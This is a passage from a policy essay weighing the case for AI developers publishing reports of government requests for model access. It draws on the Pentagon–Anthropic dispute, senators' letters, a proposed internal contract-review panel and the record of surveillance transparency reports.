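2. Officials who expect a request to become public will take that cost into account.

If both claims are true, officials will drop or narrow some of the requests they would have made in private. The closest existing proposal concerns social media. In a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Andrew Grossman and Kristin Shapiro argued that transparency could reduce government pressure on platforms to remove lawful speech. Will Duffield, a Cato analyst, turned their idea into a draft law in the Knight Institute's *Toward a Jawboning Transparency Act* (2023).

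Under Duffield's bill, an official who asks a company to restrict a person's service because of that person's protected speech or associations would have to report the request by the end of the next business day. The White House budget office would publish it within another business day, leaving out anything exempt from disclosure. An official who failed to report could lose their job or pay a penalty of up to $10,000.

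Most model-access requests would fall outside this bill because they don't concern a particular person's speech. But Duffield prefers disclosure to a ban partly because courts have struggled to say when official persuasion becomes unlawful coercion, and that reason applies to these requests too. A disclosure rule can cover every request without settling the question. OpenAI could report the request to limit GPT-5.6 without deciding whether the government had coerced it.

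Publishing requests deters only officials who want to avoid publicity, and some do not. Common Cause and its partners, citing press reports, wrote that the Pentagon meant its dispute with Anthropic to "set the tone" for its negotiations with other AI companies. Publicity was useful for that purpose. An official who quietly asks a developer to loosen a safeguard probably has more to lose from exposure.

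The format also matters. Duffield's bill would identify the agency and the request within days, whereas a half-yearly table would only add one to a total months later. The count must also be hard for officials to avoid. On social media, authorities can flag a post as a breach of the platform's own rules, and when the platform removes it, most transparency reports do not record a government demand, according to Ross.

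### Refusing is easier when others refuse too

During the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, hundreds of people signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", which circulated among current and former staff at Google and OpenAI. They believed the Pentagon was playing on each company's fear that the others would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in HRD's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*.

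The signatories wanted their employers to refuse the Pentagon's demands, and did not propose regular reports. But their reasoning extends to them:

1. A company that refuses a demand may lose business to a rival that accepts it.
2. Officials can exploit this fear as long as companies do not know one another's positions.
3. If the main developers all reported the demands they received and how they answered, each would know which of the others had refused.

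If developers published these requests, a company could refuse one at less risk to itself and might attract outside support. Fortune (2026) reported that in March more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief opposing the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. They could hardly have done this if Anthropic's refusal had stayed private.

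This argument is weaker if rivals are not refusing. In late February, Common Cause and its partners wrote that every other leading developer had already complied with the Pentagon's demands. If that was true, accurate reports from those companies would have shown Anthropic that it was alone in refusing, which might have made refusing harder.

Publication could help by showing companies what terms they can get. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the terms of its agreement to all AI companies, and it publicly quoted part of the contract, which showed competitors some of the limits the Pentagon had accepted. A developer with less bargaining power could ask for the same wording.

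This would work only if several competitors published, and xAI does not currently even count user-data requests. The reports would also have to be timely. Anthropic and the Pentagon exchanged drafts for three months, so a half-yearly report might have appeared only after the talks had collapsed, when it would have been more useful to the next company facing such a request than to Anthropic. Coordinated refusals by competitors could also raise antitrust concerns. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests that AI researchers who want to set red lines should make individual pledges to avoid that problem. Companies might similarly reduce the risk by each deciding separately to publish.

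### Reporting requires records

Ross also describes a benefit inside the company and thinks it gets too little acknowledgment. To publish a count, a company has to record each demand as it arrives and classify it consistently. A company that doesn't publish has less reason to do this carefully, or at all. Publishing therefore creates records that the company's board, an auditor or a court could use later, even if the public version is brief.

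These records would probably add more information about requests for model access than about requests for user data, because a warrant is already a document, while a model-access request may be a remark in a meeting or a deleted line in a draft contract. A note made at the time would have helped the judge in Anthropic's lawsuit, where part of the evidence was Michael's account of the December 4 meeting.

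A developer can record what a government agency asks for even if it cannot see the agency's prompts or how the agency uses the model. Forethought considers companies badly placed to police government use, partly because contracts often forbid them to keep any data.

Records can also lead a company to change its products. Ross mentions a company that changed how it collects and stores user data, partly because government demands had become broader. If a developer noticed that several agencies were asking it to weaken the same safeguard, it could set one policy instead of leaving each sales team to negotiate alone.

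A company could keep a log without publishing anything, so the argument depends on whether it would keep one voluntarily. There are reasons to doubt that it would. Companies told GNI that capturing informal government requests can require reworking their internal data systems. Forethought points out that logs of AI use create legal risk because someone may subpoena them as evidence, and a log of government requests could carry the same risk.

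Employees would also have to recognise a request when they received one. An engineer who helps an agency get fewer refusals from a model may see this as ordinary customer support. Anthropic's work to make Claude usable for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could easily have looked that way to the people doing it.

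## The case against publishing

Officials have raised most of the objections to model-access reports in disputes over other issues. The FBI opposed publishing detailed figures on user-data requests because it thought they would help adversaries. The Pentagon accused Anthropic of using the press to gain leverage in a contract negotiation. No official is known to have argued that publication would make agencies and developers less open with each other, so this objection has to be inferred from their contracts.

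### Small details can add up to a secret

In 2014 Twitter wanted to publish exact figures on the national security demands it had received, and the FBI blocked parts of the report. Jay Tabb, who later ran the FBI's National Security Branch, explained why in a declaration quoted in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland*, the lawsuit that followed. He argued that the figures would give adversaries "a roadmap" to surveillance on Twitter. A rise would suggest that investigators had become more interested in the platform, and a breakdown by type would show what they were collecting. If the report showed no demands, an adversary might conclude that Twitter was safe to use.

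Requests for models could be revealing in the same way. Suppose one developer reports that a satellite-imagery agency asked for a custom model. Another reports that the same agency wanted fewer refusals on questions about submarines, and a job advertisement shows that it is hiring experts on Arctic ice. Each fact is harmless alone. A foreign navy that reads all three can guess that the agency is building a tool to find its submarines in the Arctic, and can start hiding them better. If one of the developers had refused the agency's request, the navy would also learn that the agency still lacked something it wanted.

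Tabb expected other companies to follow Twitter's example, and thought their combined figures would provide "a comprehensive picture" of how the government used its powers. A developer cannot prevent this by checking its own report, because it doesn't know what its rivals will publish or what an adversary already has.

However, officials already disclose some of these details. CDAO (2025), the Pentagon's digital and AI office, named the companies that won its July 2025 contracts and the maximum value of each award. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, found a $3.5 million contract with the military's cyberwarfare command in a government procurement database, where anyone with a login could see it. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported September 2026 remarks by Emil Michael, the under secretary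 who had negotiated with Anthropic, about the models on Maven, a military intelligence and targeting system. Michael said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. An adversary can learn from this which commercial models to study for weaknesses.

Officials could reply that they check such statements against classified information, which a company cannot do. This is a good reason to let the government review a report before publication, but it does not justify publishing nothing.

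Reporting only totals would also remove some of the risk. The government accepted this for surveillance in 2014, when it declassified figures in broad ranges. *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Prelogar, Boynton and colleagues, 2024) quotes the FBI's view that combining categories and using ranges are "important ways" to protect its methods. EFF, a digital rights group that supports fuller reporting, also stresses that the reports give totals and do not identify targets.

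Even a published total can reveal who made the requests if there are only a few. Microsoft's total of 27,412 requests received in half a year reveals almost nothing about any one investigation. But a developer might receive only three model-access requests in that time, and people who follow military procurement could probably guess who made them. Publishing a range such as 0–99 would prevent this, but readers would learn very little from it.

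Delaying publication helps with some requests more than others. A request to hold back a model loses most of its sensitivity once the model is on sale. But a custom model may stay in service for years, and the trial judge in Twitter's case accepted that publishing even total figures years later could still do harm.

The security objection is strongest against naming the agency and the capability behind a custom model, and much weaker against publishing contract terms. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted the surveillance wording in OpenAI's agreement within days of the signing. Those clauses limit what the Pentagon may do with the system but do not reveal what it is doing.

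### Most military access is a sale

Developers compete for military contracts, and eight of the sixteen known cases were agreements or deployments that the developer apparently wanted. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) reports that OpenAI's national security chief, Katrina Mulligan, said she would want to work with the NSA if the right safeguards were in place. Calling such cases "requests" could mislead readers, because the word suggests that a government wants something the company would rather not give. Large customers also routinely ask for changes to a product or its terms. If a developer counted these requests alongside the Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, readers could take a high total as a sign of government pressure when it reflected successful sales.

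The Pentagon portrayed Anthropic as the one making demands in their dispute. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Government lawyers later told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that the disagreement was about contract terms and involved no protected speech.

Hegseth, however, threatened to do things that ordinary customers cannot. Edward Markey and Chris Van Hollen wrote in a letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) that the Pentagon was using its strongest legal powers to make a contractor accept its terms. Judge Lin similarly distinguished between ending a contract or choosing another supplier, which any customer may do, and Hegseth's barring all military contractors from dealing with Anthropic, which used the power of the state. By that test, the demand for "any lawful use" began as a customer's request and became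 a state demand on February 24, when Hegseth attached his threats to it.

A military contract can also leave a supplier with less freedom than a commercial one, even without a threat. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that standard clauses require defence contractors to keep working during a dispute, which commercial contracts seldom do. Officials also rate each contractor's performance at least once a year, and the ratings influence later awards. A developer that already supplies the military therefore risks more by refusing new terms than one still deciding whether to bid. Anthropic was in this position. Lawfare, a legal publication, points out that Hegseth's January memorandum brought the new "any lawful use" policy into conflict with existing arrangements.

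The category objection is valid against a single total, which would mislead. A report could avoid this problem by listing sales, legal orders, and requests backed by threats separately. Some cases would still be hard to classify, such as the request to limit GPT-5.6, which had no legal force but was risky to refuse.

### Publicity can provoke punishment

Anthropic's experience may discourage other developers from publicising a refusal. In his memorandum recommending the supply-chain designation, Michael complained that the company was using the talks for its "own public relations". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, more than a hundred business customers then contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the government's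 measures, if they stood, could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue. Trade associations told the court that other government contractors feared similar treatment.

Milder penalties would be harder to detect. The performance ratings that Trope describes are exempt from freedom of information requests, so outsiders could not see whether officials had lowered a company's rating after an unwelcome report. A company also cannot rely on the courts. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* notes that the early rulings on Anthropic conflicted, partly because they concerned different laws.

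Publicity can also help a company. According to the Congressional Research Service, Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store the day after Hegseth announced the designation. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May. Most of that growth probably had other causes, but it shows that a large developer, unlike a small company that depends on defence contracts, can afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer.

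Earlier administrations did not always punish a public refusal. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage, and The New York Times published the letter. Google later declined to seek further contracts for the project. According to Trope, the company still won work involving Navy ships and Air Force maintenance over the next three years, and part of a large CIA cloud contract.

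The main developers could spread some of the risk by all publishing the same table on the same day, which would give officials less reason to see any one company's report as an attack. A legal duty to report would help more. Michael accused Anthropic of exploiting the negotiations for publicity, and that accusation would be difficult to make against a company that reported because the law required it.

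Neither arrangement would protect a company that was the only one to refuse, as Anthropic may have been, because everyone could tell which company it was. An industry-wide total could hide the company's name, but it would also hide which developers had agreed. Common reporting also makes the security problem worse, because an adversary could combine figures from more companies.

### Testing depends on candour

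Publication might put at risk the kind of cooperation set out in the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents on these agreements. Under all four, the Pentagon can brief the companies on its missions and the threats it faces, and the companies brief the Pentagon on how well their models perform and what they expect future models to do. The companies also agree to forecast the risks of coming models so that the military can avoid "strategic surprise".

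Discussions between governments and AI developers about model access are most useful when people speak freely. An official who asks whether a model could help with a particular kind of cyberattack may be revealing a plan or a fear. An engineer who answers honestly may have to admit a flaw that would put off other customers. If each question might later appear in a report as a government request, lawyers on both sides would want to approve questions first, and people would probably ask fewer of them.

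Publishing could be especially disruptive to pre-release testing, because that testing is voluntary. A developer that disliked the publicity could give the testers less time with a model or stop taking part, and an agency could stop asking for difficult tests. The long history of transparency reports offers little reassurance, because those reports mostly cover legal demands, which companies cannot avoid by being less cooperative.

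Some evidence suggests that publicity irritates negotiators. In their emails, Michael and Amodei both mentioned the "noise" around their talks, and Amodei was unhappy about public statements by senior officials. But they kept exchanging drafts, and eight days after Hegseth's ultimatum, Michael thought they were close to agreement.

A narrow definition of a request would address much of this objection. A developer could count requests to use, change or withhold a model, and leave out questions, briefings and test results. The contracts The Intercept obtained describe the kinds of briefings the companies would give but don't reveal what anyone said in them.

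The definition would still cover some testing requests, such as the UK AI Security Institute's tests with key filters switched off. The institute disclosed those tests itself, which suggests that a developer can report such a request in general terms without ending the cooperation. The objection is weaker against reporting purchases, because an agency that wants a custom model has to tell the developer what it needs.

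### Companies choose what to report

Michael's complaint about public relations applies to other companies besides Anthropic. A developer that writes its own report can present a polite inquiry as a demand it refused, and leave out a change it quietly made. It can also publish during a negotiation to pressure the other side. Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military, which Lin interpreted as a complaint about public pressure.

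Discussing the risk forecasts in the Pentagon contracts, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the dangers of their own products. They have a similar conflict when they report on their dealings with governments.

OpenAI's account of its Pentagon agreement shows how a developer can publish selectively. The company called its terms stronger than Anthropic's but released only some of the clauses. When an X user pressed Mulligan for more, she disagreed that she was "obligated to share contract language". She also told a user that the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyse commercially available data at scale. The Intercept pointed out that this was false, citing a declassified 2022 intelligence report that describes the practice. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice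 Department, told the outlet that OpenAI could settle the matter only by releasing the contract. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* credits OpenAI for publishing additional terms on March 2 but calls for more information before the safeguards can be trusted.

Companies can be just as selective when they publish no report. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that mentioned "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that the Pentagon had proposed this wording and that the company had rejected it. A model-access report would have counted both the request and the refusal. OpenAI left both out of its February account of the deal, when critics were accusing it of giving in to the Pentagon, and explained them in September, after The Intercept had obtained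 the document.

Fixed categories would give companies less choice over what to disclose. Under US rules on surveillance reporting, as Prelogar and colleagues explain, a company that publishes one category of national security demand must also publish the others in the same format, even if it received no demands in them. Under a similar rule, a developer could not advertise the requests it refused while omitting those it granted. But it would still decide which conversations counted as requests, and outsiders could check those decisions only with access to its records.

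## The case for oversight by legislatures, governments and company staff instead

Members of Congress can ask for records that no company would put in a public report. In February, Common Cause and its two partner groups asked congressional committees to examine the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* quotes their view that defending Americans' constitutional rights "is Congress's job" and that Americans "should not have to rely on a private company" to do it.

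The argument against relying on company reports is that officials, rather than their suppliers, owe the public an account of how the state uses AI, and that many of the facts that matter most are classified or unknown to the developer. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that in September three senators demanded investigations into reported AI failures in US military and intelligence operations. A developer whose model runs on a classified network might never hear of such a failure and so be unable to report it.

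Congress, the agencies themselves and company employees can see things that the public cannot. Whether they provide real oversight depends on their power and their willingness to use it.

### What senators asked the companies

On March 25, 2026, Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and five other Democratic senators wrote to companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and xAI. In the letters, published by Senator Warner's office (2026), they asked each company nine questions and requested answers by April 3.

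Some of the answers would be too sensitive to publish. The senators asked which models each company had supplied to the Pentagon, on which computer systems and at which classification levels, and they offered to receive the details by classified courier. They also asked whether the company had trained or tested those models for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight, or for bulk surveillance of Americans, and requested the results if it had.

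The senators also asked whether the contracts required a human to supervise autonomous attacks, which laws the surveillance protections cited, and what testing and monitoring the company had secured. They asked when a company would go along with an unlawful use of its model, and whether its usage policy let it interfere in military decisions, as the Pentagon had accused Anthropic of wanting to do.

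Two of the senators' questions were about whether reports of misuse could reach people able to act on them. OpenAI relies partly on engineers with security clearances to check how the Pentagon uses its models. If one of them saw misuse, secrecy rules might prevent them from describing it to a chief executive without a clearance. The senators asked how cleared staff could alert uncleared leaders. They also asked when the company would tell Congress about unlawful or unethical use, and whether its contract limited its freedom to do so, which a count of government requests would not reveal.

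But the nine questions mostly concern what the companies had supplied and agreed to, and none covers Pentagon requests that the companies had refused. OpenAI could have answered all nine without mentioning the proposal for "minimal refusal rates" that The Intercept later uncovered and that OpenAI says it rejected.

### Warren's request for the contracts

On July 6, Senator Elizabeth Warren, who sits on the Armed Services Committee, wrote to seven of the eight companies with classified-network agreements (Warren, 2026). She left out OpenAI, which she had questioned in March. She requested a copy of each signed agreement, with any later changes, by July 20. She also asked how much of the military's prompts, data and outputs each company's cleared staff could see, and whether its safety researchers could stop an unacceptable use or would learn of it only afterwards. She urged the companies to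 release the full text of the agreements to the public, according to her office's *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts* (2026).

In her letter to Hegseth the same day, Warren came closer to asking for a model-access report. She asked for the terms the Pentagon had agreed with all eight companies, including "any modifications proposed during the negotiation processes". She also asked whether the terms differed between companies, whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower wording than it had offered Anthropic, and whether talks with any other developer had failed, and why. Full answers would show what companies had turned down as well as what they had accepted.

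A senator with all eight contracts could also compare them, which no developer can do because each knows only its own contract and whatever its rivals have published. The senator could see whether the Pentagon had given one company a protection that it had told another was impossible.

### The August letter on changes to models

On August 4 Warner and four other Democratic senators wrote to six senior administration officials, including the secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce. The letter, which Warner's office released, followed the June order to Anthropic and the request to OpenAI. The senators asked for an unclassified response within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

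They asked about the legal authority for changes to models, singling out cases where officials raised the prospect of export controls or another penalty if the developer did not comply. They also asked how the administration recorded these requests, citing the laws on federal records and freedom of information. If an official makes a request by phone and nobody writes it down, a later freedom of information request will find no record of it, and neither will an inspector or historian.

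The senators also asked whether a company would receive notice of a restriction, what technical evidence it could submit to contest it and whether it could appeal. Outsiders had learned nothing about any of this from Anthropic's private negotiation in June.

### What became public

The letters produced little public information. In July Warren wrote that the Pentagon had given almost no details of the contracts, despite earlier congressional requests. Companies may have answered some questions privately, especially where the answers were classified. Those answers could help a senator draft a law, but the public would still not know what the companies had agreed to.

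The administration was no more open about its review of new models. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that on August 4, the date of the senators' letter, officials told a handful of technology firms that the administration would promote the framework for these reviews at a public event but would not publish it. Groups as far apart politically as Americans for Prosperity and Public Citizen asked for its release, according to Semafor. The framework was still secret on October 6, about a month after the senators' deadline, when Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) reported that two Democratic senators were asking about the industry's influence on it.

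The Pentagon contract records that became public in September came from The Intercept's lawsuit, not from Congress. They do not include the classified-network agreements that Warren had requested.

The senators who signed the letter were in a weak position because they all belonged to the minority party and a senator's letter does not oblige anyone to reply. Congress as a whole has much stronger powers. Its committees can issue subpoenas and summon officials to testify, and it can withhold money or require regular reports by law, but using those powers normally takes a majority. When Axios asked committee leaders about the Anthropic dispute in February, a House Armed Services Committee staff member said the committee was following events but had not taken a position.

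A legal duty to report would depend less on which party controls a committee in a given year. Congress has already created a related duty in the defence authorisation act for 2025, which requires the Pentagon to report to the defence committees on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Such a report might cover a drone that runs a commercial model, but it need not mention a request to loosen the model's safeguards. The regular report that Common Cause and its partners wanted would cover all use of AI in classified systems.

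Public company reports would make this oversight easier, because legislators need to know what to ask about. The March letters said each company had "reportedly" agreed to military use of its models, so the vice chair of the Intelligence Committee was apparently relying on press reports for this basic fact. If OpenAI had published a table showing, for example, two requests to change safeguards, the senators could have asked about both and received the details by courier.

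### What government statistics could show

The US government already publishes figures on its own surveillance. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 added two neighbouring sections to Title 50 of the U.S. Code. One covers the government's own statistics, including an annual public report on surveillance orders with a "good faith estimate" of the number of targets. The other lets companies publish the national security demands they receive, in ranges. Congress provided for both in the same Act, so it did not treat government statistics as a replacement for company reports.

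Some of the government's figures go only to Congress. Since a 2024 change in the law, the FBI has had to tell the intelligence and judiciary committees every quarter how many searches it has made for information about Americans. Before that change, the U.S. Code exempted some of the FBI's searches from the agencies' statistics.

A similar report on AI could give yearly totals for:

- agreements to use commercial models on classified networks
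- custom models that agencies had commissioned
- requests to loosen or tighten a model's safeguards
- requests and orders to delay or restrict a release

A published total of requests from the whole government would have some advantages over reports from companies. It would include requests to xAI and other developers that publish nothing. It would not reveal which company had refused a request, so officials would have nobody to punish for the publicity. Officials could also check the figures against classified information before releasing them, which would address much of the FBI's objection that small details can together reveal a secret.

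Counting requests would be the hard part for agencies, as it would be for companies, because many requests have no legal form. Agencies would first have to agree on what a request is and record each one, which is why the senators' question about record-keeping matters. Officials would be tempted, as companies would, to classify awkward conversations as something other than requests.

Exemptions could also leave such a report almost empty. If it excluded the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, as the government's AI inventories do, it would omit the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" of AI models and every custom model built for intelligence work.

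An administration that will not publish the rules of a voluntary review is unlikely to release these figures on its own. Congress would probably have to require their release, as it did with surveillance figures two years after Snowden's disclosures. Even then, readers could not tell from the totals what each contract allows.

Figures from both developers and the government would be more useful than figures from either alone. If the main developers together reported twelve requests to change safeguards and the government reported four, a committee could ask about the difference. This check hardly works for surveillance demands to AI companies, because the companies can publish only ranges. It would work for model-access requests if both sides gave exact numbers.

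### A review body inside the company

Some employees see government contracts before their company signs them. In March 2026 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote a proposal to give these employees a formal role, hoping to stop Google from accepting an "any lawful use" contract with the Pentagon. He later published a version for any company as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (Turner, 2026).

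The framework bars the company's AI from being part of a system that selects and attacks targets unless a human has appropriate control over each attack. It also bars the AI from using bulk data to profile people who are not already under individual investigation. A seven-member panel would judge whether contracts respect these limits. Four members would come from AI research, two from teams that work with government customers, and one from another field, such as the law of armed conflict.

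The panel would work as follows:

1. It reviews any contract that might breach a limit before the company signs, normally within ten business days.
2. Two or three members with top-secret clearances read the classified parts and give the others an unclassified summary.
3. If the panel finds a breach, the chief scientist can go ahead anyway or refer the decision to the chief executive, who can also go ahead.
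4. Whoever overrides the panel must explain why in writing within 30 days.
5. If at least six members still object, or five where the breach concerns weapons, the panel sends the dispute to a committee of the board, which does not have to act.

The panel cannot block a contract. Its only binding power is that nobody may, without its approval, remove or weaken the systems that let the company monitor use and suspend service. Otherwise it relies on a yearly report to the company's AI employees. The report would give the number of contracts reviewed, the findings, how often the panel was denied access to information, and how often leaders overrode a finding.

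Employees could also ask about the project they work on. If leaders had overridden a finding against it, the company could not require employees to keep working on it as a condition of their job. Leaders who wanted to abolish the panel would have to give 30 days' notice and disclose its unresolved findings. Turner wanted to prevent a repeat of 2025, when Google removed the bans on weapons work and some surveillance work from its 2018 AI principles.

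The yearly report would still miss many model-access requests, because the panel reviews contracts. Neither the June order to Anthropic nor the request to limit GPT-5.6 was a contract. If a company rejected a demand before reaching an agreement, the panel might have nothing to review. The framework also lets the company reduce a model's refusals through the ordinary review process, so a request for "minimal refusal rates" might never appear in the count of overrides.

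### Why Google did not adopt it

Google signed its Pentagon contract without adopting the framework. Turner recounts in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that he sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. The senior staff never gave him an assessment.

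News of the contract broke on April 27. According to Turner, its wording on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance is not binding. Google did not announce the deal to its staff. Turner learned of it from a group chat and then resigned. When he published the framework, he wrote that no major cloud provider had adopted a comparable one.

The episode gives mixed evidence of employees' influence. About 250 of Turner's colleagues signed his petition to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, and more than 600 employees asked the company's chief executive to reject classified work. Google signed anyway, and Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several employees publicly said they had resigned over the deal. But according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, some Pentagon officials had worried that Google might back out of an agreement, partly because its researchers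 had signed the court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner also mentions that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review.

Even if Google had adopted the framework, the Pentagon would have refused Turner's terms. Turner agrees, but argues that Google could then have walked away. A panel that can only advise would have left that decision to the leaders who signed the contract. But they would have had to explain it in writing, and their AI staff would have seen the override in the next yearly report.

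The panel also depends heavily on the chief scientist, who appoints all seven members. A chief scientist who favoured military contracts could appoint people who agreed. Turner acknowledges that his design requires trusting this one person, at least until the panel is in place. He suggested that Dean lead it, but Dean did not take up the idea and left Google in August to found a company. Had the panel existed, its chair would have inherited Dean's powers over it. Embedded assessors come from outside the company and would not owe their places to the chief scientist in the same way.

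Turner designed the yearly report for employees only, but a company could publish most of it. The number of overrides does not identify an agency or reveal what a model can do. If the company published that number beside a count of government requests, readers could see how often it had accepted terms that its own reviewers thought broke its rules. Company lawyers might resist, because the framework keeps the findings under legal privilege so that people suing the company cannot obtain them. A published override would reveal to them that an adverse finding exists.

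## What surveillance transparency reports changed

Publishing model-access requests is worthwhile only if somebody acts on the information. Companies have published figures on user-data requests since 2010, so we can check whether governments, companies or the public changed in response.

A change that came after a report is weak evidence that the report caused it, because leaks, lawsuits and newspaper investigations dealt with the same surveillance practices in the same years and could also explain the change. The evidence that reports affected governments would be stronger if officials, legislators or judges relied on the figures, or if agencies changed once their requests became public while similar agencies did not. A change at a company is easier to trace to its report if it answers a specific criticism of that report. Reports have informed the public if people who have read one know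 more about surveillance than similar people who have not.

### How disclosure is supposed to work

Researchers have judged these reports against a model from Fung, Graham and Weil's *Full Disclosure* (2007). The book examines policies that make organisations publish facts about a particular risk, such as the toxic chemicals a factory releases or how easily a car rolls over. In the model, disclosure works in four steps:

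1. An organisation publishes information that outsiders lacked.
2. People see the information, understand it and act on it. A car buyer might compare rollover ratings and choose a safer car.
3. The organisation notices that people are acting differently.
4. The organisation changes what it does. The carmaker might redesign the car.

Every step has to work. Buyers may never see the ratings or may care more about the price, and a carmaker may find a way to raise its rating without making the car safer. Journalists and campaigners can help with the second step by turning technical figures into information people can use.

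User-data reports don't fit the model well, because the organisation that publishes the figures is not the one making the demands. A customer who dislikes what Verizon reports can move to T-Mobile, but will still be subject to FBI demands. The figures can affect the FBI only if a legislator, judge or senior official has both the authority and a reason to act on them.

### Parsons's study of telecommunications companies

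Christopher Parsons of the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, used this model to evaluate telecommunications companies' reports. Citizen Lab's *Chris Parsons on the (in)effectiveness of voluntarily produced transparency reports* (2017) summarises the result as "only partially effective". Companies sometimes added information to their reports, but governments did not necessarily reveal more about their own surveillance. Parsons wrote in *The (In)effectiveness of Voluntarily Produced Transparency Reports* that the reports had changed some corporate behaviour but were "largely ineffective in prodding governments to behave more accountably".

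Parsons also found that Canadian companies routinely left their voluntary help with government surveillance out of their reports. Counting legal demands made surveillance somewhat less secret but did not reveal the companies' own part in making it possible. A report on model access could have the same gap, because a count of government requests would not show what developers had offered.

The reports were still useful as a source of facts. *Do Transparency Reports Matter for Public Policy?* (Parsons, 2015), an earlier draft paper, defined an effective report as one that achieves public policy goals rather than one that makes headlines. Canadian agencies had no legal duty to disclose the full extent of their telecommunications surveillance, and the annual figures the government did publish showed contradictory trends. According to Citizen Lab's *Christopher Parsons on the effectiveness of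 telecommunications transparency reports* (2015), the first reports from four Canadian companies gave fuller totals than the government's figures.

But Parsons thought readers could not judge the significance of those totals without knowing how much data each type of request produced. One request might produce a customer's name and another months of phone records, yet each would count as one request. He wanted companies to publish their lawful intercept handbooks, which would help explain these differences.

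### Why rising counts do not prove failure

The number of requests has mostly risen at the AI companies that report, whereas one might expect it to fall if publicity deterred officials. Google also saw a sharp rise in geofence warrants, which order a company to identify people whose phones were near a certain place at a certain time. It received 982 of them in 2018 and 11,554 in 2020, according to IAPP's *Google publishes history of US geofence warrants* (2021). The three-year total was 20,932, so Google received 8,396 in 2019.

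All of that growth came before Google published the counts in August 2021, so it cannot show that publishing them failed. Even when requests rise after publication, something else may be the cause. New America observes that government requests increased as companies collected and stored more data.

A report's effect on requests is the difference between the number officials made and the number they would have made without it. Suppose police sent a company 1,000 requests one year and would have sent 3,000 the next, but sent only 2,000 because some officers feared publicity. The company's report would show that requests had doubled, even though publication had prevented another 1,000.

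Nobody can observe the missing 1,000 requests directly. If a company published one police force's requests before those of a similar force, a researcher could look for the missing requests by comparing the two. Google released its geofence counts for the whole country at once, which left no unaffected group for comparison.

The counts are also less reliable than they appear. Google's figures for geofence warrants include revised versions of the same warrant. Google has also logged corrections to its reported number of wiretap requests for 2017 to 2021 and its total number of user-data requests for 2019. Small differences between periods may therefore reflect changes in counting.

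A falling count can also be misleading. Google has since changed how it stores location data and can no longer answer most geofence warrants. If police now send Google fewer, it is probably because the warrants no longer work, and police may be looking for the same information elsewhere. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber have also received geofence warrants.

The same problem would affect figures on model access. If agencies asked for more custom models each year, the increase might show only that they were using more AI.

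### Did transparency reports lead to the USA FREEDOM Act?

The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 is the most important surveillance law Congress passed in the early years of transparency reporting. The order of events suggests that it owed much more to Edward Snowden's disclosures than to the reports. Google had been publishing reports for three years before the disclosures, but the loss of customers' trust afterwards led companies to seek the Act's provision on reporting national security demands in numerical ranges.

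Transparency reports probably influenced that part of the Act. Companies already published the reports regularly and wanted to add a category, so they could tell Congress exactly what they needed. The provision changed what companies could say about surveillance without changing what the government could collect.

The Act also ended the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The leaks explain this change much better than transparency reports do. The first Snowden document published in the press was a secret order requiring a Verizon subsidiary to hand over records of its customers' calls every day. Verizon had no transparency report at the time. A report that counted orders would have recorded this one as a single demand, without showing that it covered millions of people.

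David Lieber, a privacy lawyer at Google, gave the reports more credit. At a New America event in 2019, he said they had been important in informing policy debates and had helped hold governments and companies accountable. But he was defending his own company's practice and speaking about policy in general. A committee report or a speech in Congress that used company figures to argue for limits on surveillance would be stronger evidence.

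Broader research on surveillance supports the view that leaks come first. Viola and Laidler write in *Trust and Transparency in an Age of Surveillance* that the public usually learns about secret programmes from whistleblowers or the press. Those disclosures then lead to calls for reform, often including more transparency.

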